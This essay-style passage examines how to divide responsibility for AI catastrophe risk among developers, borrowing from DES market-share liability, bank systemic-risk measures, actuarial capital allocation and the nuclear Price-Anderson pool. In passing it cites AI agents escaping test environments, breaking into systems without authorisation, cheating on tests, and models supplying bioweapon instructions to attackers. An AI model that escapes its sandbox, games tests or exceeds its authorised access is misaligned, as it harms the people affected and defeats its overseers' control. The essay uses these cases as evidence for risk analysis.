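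The incidents provide much weaker data on developers. The reports use different units (escapes for OpenAI, cases for Anthropic, victims for Google), and an analyst could count the July attack as one incident or as 1,200 misbehaving agents. Calculating an incident rate would also require knowing how many tests each company ran. Multiplying the raw counts by computing power would count a company's size twice, since a larger company that runs more tests will have more incidents anyway.

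An incident enters the count only if somebody detects it and somebody makes it public:

reported incidents = actual incidents × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

Suppose two developers each have ten break-ins by their agents. One detects 80% of them and publishes every case it finds, and the other detects 40% and publishes half. The public sees eight incidents at the first company and two at the second, so the more careful and honest company looks four times as dangerous. The victim made the July attack public on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed its part. If the victims don't notice the break-ins and the developer doesn't check its own logs, no incidents would be recorded against it.

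The Future of Life Institute's index counts incident reporting in a company's favour. The same disclosure could therefore lower a company's hazard rate if the rate is based on the index, and raise it if the rate is based on a count of incidents.

Reports collected from the public have a similar bias. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 complaints about AI agents, 237 of them about unauthorised access. The complaints come from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, where programmers post, so products popular with programmers will appear more often. The organisers describe the entries as reports, not verified events.

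### Market-share liability

American courts have used market share as a proxy to divide damages when nobody could tell which company had caused the harm. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women the drug DES to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made DES, and by the time the daughters fell ill, few could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed a daughter to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay a part of the damages equal to its share of DES sales, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. The court expected each company to pay, over many cases, for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

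The method relied on the companies making DES to the same formula, so that a pill from one was as dangerous as a pill from another. In the formula for proxy shares, every company therefore had the same hazard rate, which cancels out and leaves only exposure. Where hazard rates differ, market shares can be far from shares of the harm. If three products sell equally well and one is ten times as dangerous as each of the others, dividing the harm by market share assigns that product a third of it, although it causes 83%.

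Later courts disagreed about how strict to be. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court went further than California and made a company pay in proportion to its share of the national market, even if it could prove it had not made the particular pills. The court reasoned that liability should match the risk each company had created for the public as a whole, which is close to dividing a risk before anyone has been harmed. But the same court refused to extend this approach to guns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), because guns are not identical and their makers' sales practices create different amounts of risk. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected it for lead paint in 1997, partly because the pigments differed in toxicity.

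Wisconsin's approach might suit AI better. In *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), its Supreme Court let juries consider market share alongside other facts about each company, such as whether it had tested the drug and warned of the dangers. This allows for different hazard rates, but the jury must decide how much each fact should count.

Market-share liability requires interchangeable products, such as drugs made from a single formula, and AI models fall far short of this. Their cheating rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%, and even two models from the same company can differ several-fold. Market-share liability is meant for cases where no one can tell whose product caused the harm. Such cases may also be less common with AI, since a company's records will often show whose model an agent was running.

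The closest parallel to DES would be an anonymous attack using instructions that any of several models could have supplied. Even then, market share alone would ignore differences in safeguards. If an attacker was equally likely to have made a single attempt on Gemini 4 Neon or GPT-6.2 Astra, market shares would divide responsibility evenly. Based on Gray Swan's figures for biological weapons, the odds that the instructions came from Neon rather than Astra would be 68% to 32%, assuming that the attacker's methods resembled the testers'.

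## How bank regulators attribute systemic risk

Unlike courts, which divide damages after the harm, bank regulators have to divide a risk beforehand, because they want each bank to hold enough capital to prevent the next crisis. A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators have far more data on this risk than anyone has on AI catastrophe, and economists have tested the regulators' methods against real crises.

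### Why regulators wanted a figure for each bank

In September 2008 the US authorities gave emergency support to the insurer AIG because they feared what its failure would do to the economy. In 1995 the Bank of England had let the merchant bank Barings fail, judging correctly that this would hardly affect other banks. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) uses these cases to explain why regulators need to know how much each institution matters to the whole system. Regulators are concerned with systemic risk, the risk that the whole system fails, but their tools, such as capital requirements and insurance premiums, apply to one institution at a time.

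Before the 2008 financial crisis, the rules mostly limited each bank's risk in isolation and overlooked banks' effects on one another. A bank in trouble sells assets quickly, which lowers their price and causes losses for every other bank that holds them. The seller doesn't pay for those losses, so it has too little reason to avoid them. *Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) proposed a tax on each bank based partly on its expected contribution to a crisis. Such a tax requires an estimate of each bank's contribution, and economists have developed several ways to calculate one.

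| Measure | Question | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR | How much worse are the system's bad weeks when this bank is in distress? | Weekly share prices |
| Marginal expected shortfall | How much does this bank lose on the market's worst days? | Daily share prices |
| SRISK | How much capital would this bank lack after a market crash? | Share prices and debts |
| Shapley share | How much risk does this bank add, averaged over all groups of banks? | A model of how banks fail together |

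### CoVaR

Banks commonly measure their own risk by value at risk, the loss that they will exceed only with some small probability. If a bank's weekly value at risk is 15% at the 99% level, its shares lose more than 15% in one week out of a hundred. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in a given condition. The measure of systemic risk is a difference between two such figures:

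ΔCoVaR = system's value at risk when the bank's loss equals its own value at risk − system's value at risk when the bank has a median week

In *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated ΔCoVaR for 1,823 American financial companies from share prices between 1971 and 2013. For each company, they fitted a line that predicts the system's loss in a one-in-a-hundred week from the company's own loss. They then multiplied the line's slope by the gap between the company's value at risk and its median loss. If the slope is 0.3 and a bank loses 15% in a one-in-a-hundred week and nothing in a median week, its ΔCoVaR is 4.5 percentage points. Multiplying that by the bank's market value gives a figure in dollars.

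A high ΔCoVaR may mean that the bank's distress harms the financial system, or that the same shock hurts both. Adrian and Brunnermeier wanted to include both possibilities because many small banks with the same investments can be as dangerous as one large bank. If a large bank split into ten identical copies, each copy would have the same ΔCoVaR as the original. Each copy's with-and-without share, however, could be close to zero, as it is for three AI labs that all succeed or fail together.

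ΔCoVaR avoids the problem of overdetermination, but it does not show what would happen if a bank were absent, and the banks' percentages don't sum to the system's risk. Adrian and Brunnermeier advise against using the measure to set taxes.

### Effect on the system and exposure to it

The probability of a financial crisis given a firm's distress can differ greatly from the probability of the firm's distress given a crisis. Suppose the financial system is in crisis in 5% of years. A venture-capital firm, which makes risky bets on young companies, is in distress in 40% of years, including four-fifths of the crisis years. A large bank is in distress in only 5% of years, also including four-fifths of the crisis years.

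The firm and the bank are equally exposed to a crisis, since each has an 80% chance of distress when one occurs. But the chance of a crisis is only 10% when the firm is in distress (4 years out of 40), compared with 80% when the bank is (4 out of 5). A regulator who ranked companies by exposure would treat the two alike, although the bank's distress is a far stronger sign of danger to everyone else. Even the 80% figure does not prove that the bank causes crises, because a crisis could just as well cause the bank's distress.

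### Marginal expected shortfall

Marginal expected shortfall measures a bank's exposure by averaging its losses on the stock market's worst 5% of days over a year, or about a dozen days. For Bear Stearns, an investment bank, the figure was 3.15% in the year to June 2007.

Acharya and colleagues nevertheless call it a contribution because, if the bad days are those of the banking sector itself, the sector's average loss on them is the sum of each bank's average loss multiplied by its weight in the sector. Suppose three banks make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the sector and lose 2%, 4% and 6% on its bad days. They contribute 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2 percentage points to a total loss of 3.4%. Unlike those from ΔCoVaR, these shares add up to the total, but they don't identify who caused the losses.

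The measure also ignores debt. Its highest-ranked companies before the crisis included stock exchanges and the property company CB Richard Ellis, none of which had borrowed heavily. Freddie Mac, a mortgage company with assets of about 21 times its market value, ranked only 61st out of 102 the year before it collapsed.

### SRISK

SRISK adds debt to the calculation. It is the capital that a bank would lack after a market crash:

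SRISK = 8% × (debt + equity after the crash) − equity after the crash

Equity here is the market value of the bank's shares, and 8% is roughly the capital that well-run large banks keep in normal times. *SRISK* (Brownlees and Engle, 2017) defines a crash as a fall of more than 10% in the stock market over a month. It estimates a bank's loss in a crash by simulating many possible months for the market and the bank together, keeping those in which the market crashes, and averaging the bank's losses.

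Suppose that three banks would each lose half of their equity in a crash. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Bank | Debt | Equity after the crash | Capital needed | SRISK | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 900 | 50 | 76 | 26 | 67% |
| Y | 450 | 25 | 38 | 13 | 33% |
| Z | 400 | 50 | 36 | −14 | 0% |

Z has more capital than it needs, but Brownlees and Engle count its surplus as zero because, in a crisis, spare capital is unlikely to reach banks that are short of capital. If they counted Z's surplus, the shares would be 104%, 52% and −56%. The case for counting Lab C's negative share in the three-lab race is stronger, because C lowers the risk without having to transfer anything to A or B.

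### Shapley shares for banks

Tarashev and colleagues calculated Shapley shares with a model of how banks fail together. Its inputs are each bank's size, its probability of default and its exposure to shocks that affect all banks. They measured risk as the average loss in the worst 0.2% of outcomes and divided it among the banks.

In a hypothetical system of 20 equally large banks, each bank had a 0.1% chance of default. Raising ten banks' exposure to common shocks from well below that of the others to well above it increased those ten banks' combined share of systemic risk from 44% to 60%. Each bank's chance of default stayed the same, but the ten became more likely to fail together.

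In another system, three big banks made up 40% of the total by size. Their share of the risk was 43% when the rest of the system consisted of five small banks and 68% when it consisted of 25, although nothing about the big banks had changed. Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016) later proved in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* that, all else equal, a bank's importance to the system grows more than proportionally with its size.

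The risk of an AI catastrophe is more like the risk of crossing a threshold than a sum of losses. Garratt, Webber and Willison adapt the method to thresholds in *Using Shapley’s asymmetric power index to measure banks’ contributions to systemic risk*. They define the danger as total losses passing a critical level, and use a generalised Shapley value to divide the risk of this among the banks.

### The score used in law

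International rules on capital use none of these measures. They rely on a proxy share devised by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets standards for its members to put into law. Supervisors calculate each large bank's share of the world total in five categories, using a sample of the largest banks to represent the world:

- size
- interconnectedness, such as lending to and borrowing from other financial companies
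- substitutability, or how hard it would be to replace services such as payments
- complexity, such as holdings of derivatives and assets that are hard to value
- activity across borders

The bank's score is the average of the five shares. A bank with shares of 4%, 3%, 2%, 3% and 3% scores 3%, or 300 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The score determines how much extra capital the bank must hold. This extra capital is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

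| Score in basis points | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

A bank with a score of 300 basis points faces a surcharge of 1.5%, so if it has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it needs an extra $15 billion of capital. At 330 basis points, the extra capital would be $20 billion, so a bank near a boundary between surcharge levels has a reason to reduce whatever counts toward its score.

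The extra capital required grows faster than the bank, as the proof about size suggests it should. If a bank doubles its business and its score rises from 150 to about 300, its surcharge rises from 1% to 1.5% of assets. Its assets have also doubled, so the extra capital triples.

Weighting the categories equally is a judgement. If only size counted, the bank in the example would score 400 and face a 2% capital surcharge. Some evidence does support using several categories. When Tarashev and colleagues applied their method to 20 large international banks, size, riskiness and exposure to common shocks were each an incomplete proxy for a bank's systemic importance.

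The committee designed the score to reflect how much damage a bank's failure would do, and deliberately left out how likely the failure is. In terms of the formula for proxy shares, the score measures exposure and omits the hazard rate. Two banks with equal scores face the same surcharge even if one is twice as likely to fail, and other capital rules have to account for that difference.

### How well the measures ranked the losers of 2008

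Acharya and colleagues ranked financial companies by combining marginal expected shortfall with leverage, the ratio of a company's assets to its market value, using data up to June 2007. Bear Stearns came first, followed by Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch. Within 15 months all five had gone bankrupt, come under government control or been forced into a sale.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the weights on leverage and marginal expected shortfall to fit companies' losses in the crisis. Leverage also explained about four times as much of those losses as marginal expected shortfall did, so a regulator in 2007 who had looked for the most leveraged companies would have found many of the same ones. Share-price volatility would not have helped, since it explained almost none of the differences in losses.

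Brownlees and Engle ranked companies without this kind of hindsight. In early 2005, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were already among the companies with the highest SRISK. But Citigroup and AIG seemed to have enough capital until July 2007, and soon afterwards became two of the largest contributors. SRISK leaves out off-balance-sheet commitments, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

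They also tested whether SRISK in March 2008 predicted how much emergency funding each company would later take from the Federal Reserve. Companies' industry, size, volatility and earlier share-price falls explained 18.2% of the variation, and adding SRISK improved this slightly, to 21.5%.

*Systemic Risk Measures* (Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret, 2025) is the longest test of the market-based measures, covering 21 periods of financial stress in the United States between 1902 and 2023. The measures were better at ranking companies within a crisis than at predicting one. Most of them tend to be low before a crisis because markets are often calm while the danger builds up. Two of the three researchers helped invent the measures, but they report the weak results along with the strong ones.

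SRISK relative to market value predicted which banks would fail within a year better than a model based on ordinary accounts. Given one bank that was about to fail and one that wasn't, it ranked the failing bank as riskier about 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the accounting model. The accounting model did better over three and five years. Market-based measures were much weaker at predicting how banks' shares would behave in a crisis. The best market-based model explained about 4% of the differences in volatility between banks and 1% of the differences in returns.

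### How often the measures disagree

Some disagreement would remain even with perfect data. Suppose two banks' returns are equally correlated with the market's, but one bank's returns are twice as volatile. If returns follow a normal distribution, marginal expected shortfall is twice as high for the volatile bank, while ΔCoVaR is the same for both, because it measures what happens in each bank's own one-in-a-hundred week, however mild that week is. Acharya and colleagues count this against ΔCoVaR and prefer to compare banks in the same crisis. Adrian and Brunnermeier reply in effect that using a fixed loss would be unfair to cautious banks, for which that loss would be a much more extreme event.

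Brownlees and Engle found that rankings by SRISK had mostly positive but modest correlations with rankings by other measures. Even a single measure can give different rankings with different data. Acharya and colleagues calculated marginal expected shortfall for 40 companies, once from share prices and once from the price of insurance against each company's default. The correlation between the two rankings was only 23%, where 100% would mean an identical order.

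*Multivariate Markov-Switching models and tail risk interdependence* (Bernardi, Maruotti and Petrella, 2018) used Shapley values to make CoVaR-style shares for five large American banks sum to the total. The banks' shares and ranking changed dramatically during financial turmoil, when a regulator would most want to rely on them.

### How wide the errors are

Measures of extreme events use very little of the data. The average company in Adrian and Brunnermeier's sample had 736 weeks of share prices, and only about seven of those weeks fall in the worst 1%.

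In *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?* (2015), Danielsson, James and colleagues estimated what fraction of dangerous banks a regulator could identify beyond a reasonable doubt if the measures were conceptually perfect and the only errors came from limited data. They assumed that the riskiest tenth of banks were the dangerous ones, and used five years of daily prices at a time for the 200 largest American financial companies. On average, a regulator could identify 39% of the dangerous banks with marginal expected shortfall and 6% with CoVaR.

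They compared this with the accuracy a regulator needs. A regulator can demand high capital only from the banks it has identified, or from all banks. The targeted policy is better if

fraction identified ≥ (C − K) ÷ (C − dK)

where C is the expected yearly cost of crises if no dangerous bank holds high capital, K is the yearly cost of making every bank hold it, and d is the fraction of banks that are dangerous. With estimates of 2.64% of national output for C, 0.72% for K and 10% for d, the regulator has to identify 75% of the dangerous banks.

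Neither measure identifies close to enough of the dangerous banks. When 39% are identified, the targeted policy costs 1.64% of output a year, mostly from crises started by banks the regulator missed, while the blanket policy costs 0.72%. This conclusion depends on crises being expensive. If C were only 0.8%, identifying 11% of the dangerous banks would be enough, and marginal expected shortfall would meet that threshold. The conclusion also depends on requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A regulator with a lower standard would catch more dangerous banks but burden more safe ones.

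### What carries over to AI developers

The Basel score is the easiest method to copy, since a regulator could average each developer's shares of computing power, revenue and users. For the three labs in the earlier example of proxy shares, the averages are 30% for A, 30% for B and 40% for C. Averaging settles the dispute over which measure to use, but it gives the largest share to C, the most careful lab. If C's hazard rate is half that of the others, weighting the averages by hazard rate changes the shares to 37.5% for A, 37.5% for B and 25% for C.

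Leaving out the hazard rate is more defensible for banks than for AI developers, because bank failures do very different amounts of damage. Human extinction would be equally bad whichever developer caused it. Developers differ in how likely they are to cause it, and the Basel score omits that probability.

The distinction between effect and exposure applies well to AI developers. Suppose B's agents break out of their test environments mainly when other developers' agents do, because they all share a fault. B is highly exposed to that fault, but fixing B's agents alone would do little for the others. But if several rivals train their models on the outputs of A's model, a fault in A's model could spread to theirs, and a regulator should start with A. The regulator would need evidence about how the models were made to tell these cases apart, because the models could fail together in either.

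The measures based on share prices do not work for AI catastrophe. A developer's share price reflects what its investors expect to gain or lose, so it can rise as the developer's systems become more powerful and more dangerous. Investors also have no more reason to price in extinction than traders in prediction markets do. SRISK also measures a shortfall in the capital available to absorb losses, and no amount of capital could absorb human extinction.

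AI developers also lack a history of crises. To estimate losses in a crash from ordinary bad days on the stock market, which are much milder, Acharya and colleagues had to assume that extreme losses follow a regular mathematical pattern. They could check the results against the crash of 2008. Anyone who extrapolates from cheating in tests, or from the break-ins of 2026, to a catastrophe has to make a similar assumption without a past AI catastrophe to check it against.

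Comparing targeted and blanket rules requires only rough costs, not such a history. Suppose the expected cost of AI catastrophe is 100 times the cost of imposing strict safety rules on every developer, and a tenth of developers are dangerous. By Danielsson and colleagues' formula, a regulator would have to identify 99% of the dangerous developers before it made sense to exempt the rest. This assumes strict rules would remove the danger, as high capital does in their model of banks. If the rules removed only part of it, both policies would leave more risk, but the blanket policy would still cover the dangerous developers the regulator had missed.

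## How actuaries divide catastrophe losses

Property insurers also have too few past disasters to learn from, though their shortage is milder. The worst earthquake an insurer has to survive may never have struck the buildings it covers, so actuaries simulate earthquakes to estimate the losses. The insurer holds capital against such a disaster, and the actuaries then have to divide that capital among thousands of policies.

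House fires mostly destroy one building at a time, so an insurer with many policies can pay for them out of the year's premiums. An earthquake damages thousands of insured buildings at once, so the insurer needs a large stock of capital to pay the claims. The shareholders who provide this capital expect a return every year, whether or not there is an earthquake. Each premium therefore includes a charge for the capital, called the risk load. Together, these charges need to give shareholders the return they expect without being so high that customers can find a cheaper insurer.

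### One table and four answers

A catastrophe model is a program that simulates many possible disasters and calculates the damage each would do to the insured buildings. It produces an event-loss table, which lists each event's probability and the loss it would cause. Here is a small example for an insurer with two accounts, A and B, with losses in millions of dollars. At most one event happens in a year.

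| Event | Probability | A's loss | B's loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 1% | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Event 2 | 1% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 98% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the insurer holds enough capital to cover its average loss in the worst 1% of years, a measure known as expected shortfall. The worst years for the two accounts together are those with event 1, so the insurer needs $150 million to cover both. It would need $100 million to cover A alone, because of event 1, and $100 million to cover B alone, because of event 2.

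| Rule | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone risk | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| With-and-without share | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Shapley share | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Euler share | 100 | 50 | 150 |

Dropping either account would leave a requirement of 100, so each has a with-and-without share of 50. The Shapley share averages the 100 that an account adds if it joins first and the 50 it adds if it joins second. The Euler share is the account's own loss in event 1, the worst case for the two accounts combined.

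If shareholders expect 20% a year on their capital, the insurer has to collect $30 million. Charges based on stand-alone risk would raise $40 million, and charges based on with-and-without shares would raise only $20 million. Shapley and Euler shares both raise exactly $30 million, but A pays $15 million under Shapley and $20 million under Euler. B has a larger average loss than A ($1.5 million a year against $1 million), yet under Euler it pays half as much for capital, because B's worst year is not the insurer's worst year.

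The definition of the worst case can matter more than the choice of rule. If the insurer averages its losses over the worst 2% of years, both events count and it needs $125 million. All four rules then assign $50 million to A and $75 million to B.

### The Euler rule

An account's Euler share measures how fast the total risk rises as the account grows:

account's share = rise in total risk when the account grows by a small fraction ÷ that fraction

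If A grows by 1%, the loss in event 1 rises from 150 to 151, so A's share is 1 ÷ 1%, or 100. If B grows by 1%, the loss rises to 150.5, which gives B 50.

When expected shortfall is the measure, an account's Euler share always equals its average loss in the joint worst cases. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) uses this result to divide a bank's capital among business units and then among types of loss within each unit. The shares remain consistent at both levels, so nobody gains by splitting an account. If A were split into two accounts with half the losses each, each would have an Euler share of 50 and B would keep its 50, but A's combined Shapley share would rise from 75 to 83.3.

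*Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) sets out the formula's conditions. Euler shares add up to the total only if risk scales with size, so that doubling every account doubles the risk. If combining accounts also never creates extra risk, an account's Euler share is at most its stand-alone risk and at least its with-and-without share. A's and B's shares are both within these limits.

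Tasche's main argument for the rule is that it correctly identifies which business to expand. Suppose A earns $9 million a year and B earns $6 million, so the insurer earns 10% on its capital of $150 million. A earns 9% on its Euler share of the capital and B earns 12%, which suggests expanding B. Growing B by 1% does raise the overall return slightly above 10%, while growing A by 1% lowers it. Shapley shares would suggest expanding A instead, because A earns 12% on its share and B earns 8%. Tasche proves that, where risk changes smoothly with size, only Euler shares are a reliable guide to small changes.

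A small change in one loss can make Euler shares jump. If event 2 cost B $149 million, A's share would still be 100. At $151 million, event 2 becomes the worst case for A and B combined, and A's share falls to zero although nothing about A has changed. A catastrophe model with thousands of events makes such jumps smaller, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have only a handful of scenarios.

Scaling is also difficult to apply to AI because a probability cannot exceed 100%. In the first version of the three-lab race, where every lab's system has a 90% chance of causing disaster, the aggregate risk is 89.28%, so it cannot double. Small changes in the labs' sizes can still be used to divide the risk, but the result depends on how a lab's "size" is defined.

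If size means the chance that a lab's system causes disaster, the aggregate risk scales for small changes, and the Euler shares exactly equal the outcome shares of 29.76 points each. If size means the chance of building a decisive system, each lab's share is 2.88 points, the same as its with-and-without share, and most of the risk goes unassigned. An analyst applying the rule to AI has to decide whether to measure the effect of making labs slightly safer or of making them slightly less likely to build a decisive system.

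### What a renewing customer should pay

An insurer can run its catastrophe model with and without a new customer and charge for the difference. Mango (1998), in *An Application of Game Theory*, showed that this works when customers join but not when they renew.

Mango's example has two accounts, X and Y, and measures risk by the standard deviation of losses. X joins first and pays a risk load of $1,462, and Y joins second and pays $117, for a total of $1,579. When both renew, the insurer treats each as though it were the last to join. Y still pays $117, but X pays only $1,376, which leaves the insurer $85 short. If the insurer instead measures risk by variance (the square of the standard deviation), it collects $1,779 on renewal, which is $200 too much, because it charges each account in full for their covariance, the extra variance they create by losing money in the same events.

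Mango calls the missing property renewal additivity, meaning that the charges on renewal should add up to the charge for the whole portfolio. Shapley shares have this property. When charges are based on variance, averaging over every order of joining reduces to a short formula, in which an account's share is its own variance plus its covariance with the rest of the portfolio. An actuary can therefore calculate exact Shapley shares for thousands of accounts without listing any orders. On renewal, X pays $1,453 and Y pays $126.

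Mango was still not satisfied, because the Shapley value splits the joint part of the risk equally between two accounts, however different they are. If one account loses 100 times as much as another in every event, the small account pays for half of the joint part. Mango's alternative divides the joint part event by event in proportion to each account's losses, so the small account would pay for 1/101 of it. In the example, Y's charge falls to $66.

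Y's risk load on renewal is $226, $126 or $66, depending on how the two accounts share their joint risk, although the event-loss table is the same in all three cases. The same choice would arise for two AI developers whose models share a flaw, if one had a hundred times as many users as the other, and a better forecast of the damage would not settle it.

### Requirements that conflict

Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, started from the properties that a reasonable division should have. Buch and Dorfleitner, in *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle*, restate Denault's three axioms, which apply to shares that already add up to the total:

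- No undercut: no group of accounts has a combined share greater than the risk it would have on its own.
- Symmetry: as in Shapley's axioms, accounts that add equal risk get equal shares.
- Riskless allocation: an account that holds only cash reduces the required capital by exactly the amount of cash.

Denault preferred the Aumann-Shapley value, which is the average of what each account adds to the risk as all the accounts grow together from nothing to full size. It equals the Euler share when risk scales with size, but can differ widely from it otherwise. In the second version of the three-lab race, if a lab's size is measured by its chance of building a decisive system, the Aumann-Shapley value for C, the careful lab, is −2.45 points. This matches C's Shapley share, while its Euler figure is −16.96.

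The two-account example shows that Euler shares can violate symmetry. A and B each add 100 to an empty portfolio and 50 to a portfolio that contains the other, yet their Euler shares are 100 and 50. Buch and Dorfleitner prove that, under standard conditions on the risk measure, Euler shares always satisfy symmetry only if the measure is linear. The total risk is then the sum of the separate risks, so there is no diversification benefit to divide. They note that mathematicians have interpreted the symmetry axiom in several ways, which may be why Denault's verdict was more favourable.

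Shapley shares satisfy symmetry but can fail the no-undercut axiom. Suppose account P loses 100 in event 1, and accounts Q and R each lose 100 in event 2. Each event has a 1% chance, and the insurer needs 200 in capital to cover the worst 1% of years. The Shapley shares are 33.3 for P and 83.3 each for Q and R. The shares of P and Q total 116.7, but the two would need only 100 on their own, so they would do better to insure elsewhere. With Euler shares of 0, 100 and 100, no group gains by leaving, but P pays nothing for capital.

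In *On the impossibility of fair risk allocation*, Csóka and Pintér (2014) prove that no allocation rule can always satisfy no undercut, symmetry and strong monotonicity when risk is measured with coherent risk measures, a standard class that includes expected shortfall. Strong monotonicity requires that an account's share not fall if the account adds at least as much risk to every group as it did before.

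For AI developers, the no-undercut condition is the easiest of these conditions to give up, because labs cannot separate their share of a global catastrophe from everyone else's the way policyholders can move to another insurer. This favours Shapley shares over Euler shares for dividing a fixed cost fairly. If a regulator wants to know which small improvement would reduce the risk most, Tasche's argument for Euler shares still applies.

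Finance experts have not settled on one rule either. Bauer and Zanjani find that the best rule for a profit-maximising institution depends heavily on its circumstances, including whether its customers are fully insured against its failure. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, compare the main rules on simulated and realistic bank portfolios and prefer the Shapley value as a compromise between accuracy and the amount of computation required. They report that banks often use a simpler rule, which scales down each unit's stand-alone risk so that the risks sum to the total, ignoring how the units interact.

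Scaringi and Bianchetti also propose ways to remove negative shares, which can be awkward in practice. One method sets them to zero and shrinks the other shares in proportion. In the second version of the three-lab race, this would give A and B 34.72 points each and C nothing. Another method drops the minus sign and then rescales all the shares, which would give C 2.29 points. The shares would again add up to the total, but a lab that lowers the average risk would appear to raise it.

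### Dividing one AI system's risk among its parts

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) apply this kind of division to AI, but they divide a single system's risk among its components rather than an industry's risk among its companies. They define the system's risk as the expected harm from its behaviour and treat it as approximately the sum of three shares, for datasets, hardware and models. Each component has a budget that its share should not exceed.

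Suppose the budgets are 2, 1 and 3 units of harm, and the current shares are 1, 1 and 3.5. The total of 5.5 is within the overall budget of 6, but the model's share of 3.5 exceeds its budget of 3. CENTRY would then restrict or reconfigure the model, even though the datasets are well under their budget.

CENTRY has no event-loss table from which to calculate the shares, so it compares what the AI system receives and does with what CENTRY predicted, and infers which component probably explains the difference. Developers can train it on earlier cases in which experiments or investigations identified the cause. The paper proves several guarantees about staying within the budgets, but they depend on assumptions such as well-calibrated risk estimates, which would be hardest to obtain for a catastrophe that has never happened.

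Banerjee and Raju call the division operational and do not claim that the components cause harm independently. They also accept that behaviour alone may not determine a unique set of shares. If a system is dangerous only because it combines data on pathogens with a model capable of using that data, the share of the joint risk assigned to each depends on the analyst's method of calibration. Mango's division of covariance raises the same problem, but here the analyst has no table of losses on which to base the division.

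### Pooling when nobody can price the risk

Catastrophe models work because scientists understand earthquakes and storms well enough to simulate them. In the 1950s, American insurers could not simulate reactor accidents this way because the nuclear industry was new. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and arranged for compensation within that limit. The current system divides most of the cost of a serious accident only after it has happened.

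According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private liability insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country split the excess equally per reactor. Their payments are called retrospective premiums because they are due only after an accident.

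The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) set the current maximum retrospective premium at $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident. An owner has to pay at most $24,714,000 of that in any year. With 95 reactors in the pool, the premiums can raise about $15 billion. A possible 5% surcharge would raise the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total, including private insurance, to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

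Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage. The site's own policy pays the first $500 million. Owners pay the rest at $47.4 million for each of the 95 reactors, including the one that had the accident, and can spread the payment over two years. In the formula for proxy shares, this amounts to giving every reactor the same exposure and hazard rate, so nobody has to estimate beforehand which one is most dangerous. The drawback is that a careful owner pays as much per reactor for another owner's accident as that owner does.

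Equal shares still require a rule about what counts as one reactor. The law treats a plant with several small reactors as a single reactor, within limits on their size. Six 120-megawatt reactors at such a plant would together owe up to $165.9 million, rather than the $995.6 million they would owe if counted separately.

No accident has yet required money from the pool. The most expensive U.S. accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, well within the private insurance. A larger accident could easily exhaust both layers. In the Fukushima disaster of 2011, three reactors released radiation and damages to the public passed $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service compares this with the $47.8 billion that would be available for a similar accident in the United States. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the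 rest, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst possible accidents. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of compensation, probably sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

A pool of AI developers would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. If the nine companies graded by the Future of Life Institute each owed the nuclear maximum of $158 million, they would raise $1.4 billion. To cover $100 billion of damage, the threshold the Forecasting Research Institute used in its question about a smaller catastrophe, each would owe $11.1 billion. That is more than OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the smallest companies could not pay it.

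### Pricing one AI developer against another

An insurer that covered AI developers separately would need an event-loss table with a column for each developer. Cheating rates and records of break-ins are weak evidence of how often each developer's systems might cause a loss. They are even weaker evidence of which developers would suffer losses in the same event, and this overlap can affect the price of coverage more than the frequency of losses does.

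Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 billion loss, and the insurer again holds capital for the worst 1% of years at a cost of 20%. Each developer's average loss is $10 million a year in both of the following cases.

| How losses occur | Capital needed | Capital per developer | Yearly premium per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $1.44 billion | $144 million | $39 million |
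| All together, from a shared flaw | $10 billion | $1 billion | $210 million |

The premium is more than five times as high if the developers share a flaw, even though no single developer is more likely to cause a loss. An insurer that looked only at each developer's own test results would miss most of what determines the price. Insurers also have reason to offer a discount to a developer whose models are unlike the others, even if those models fail just as often.

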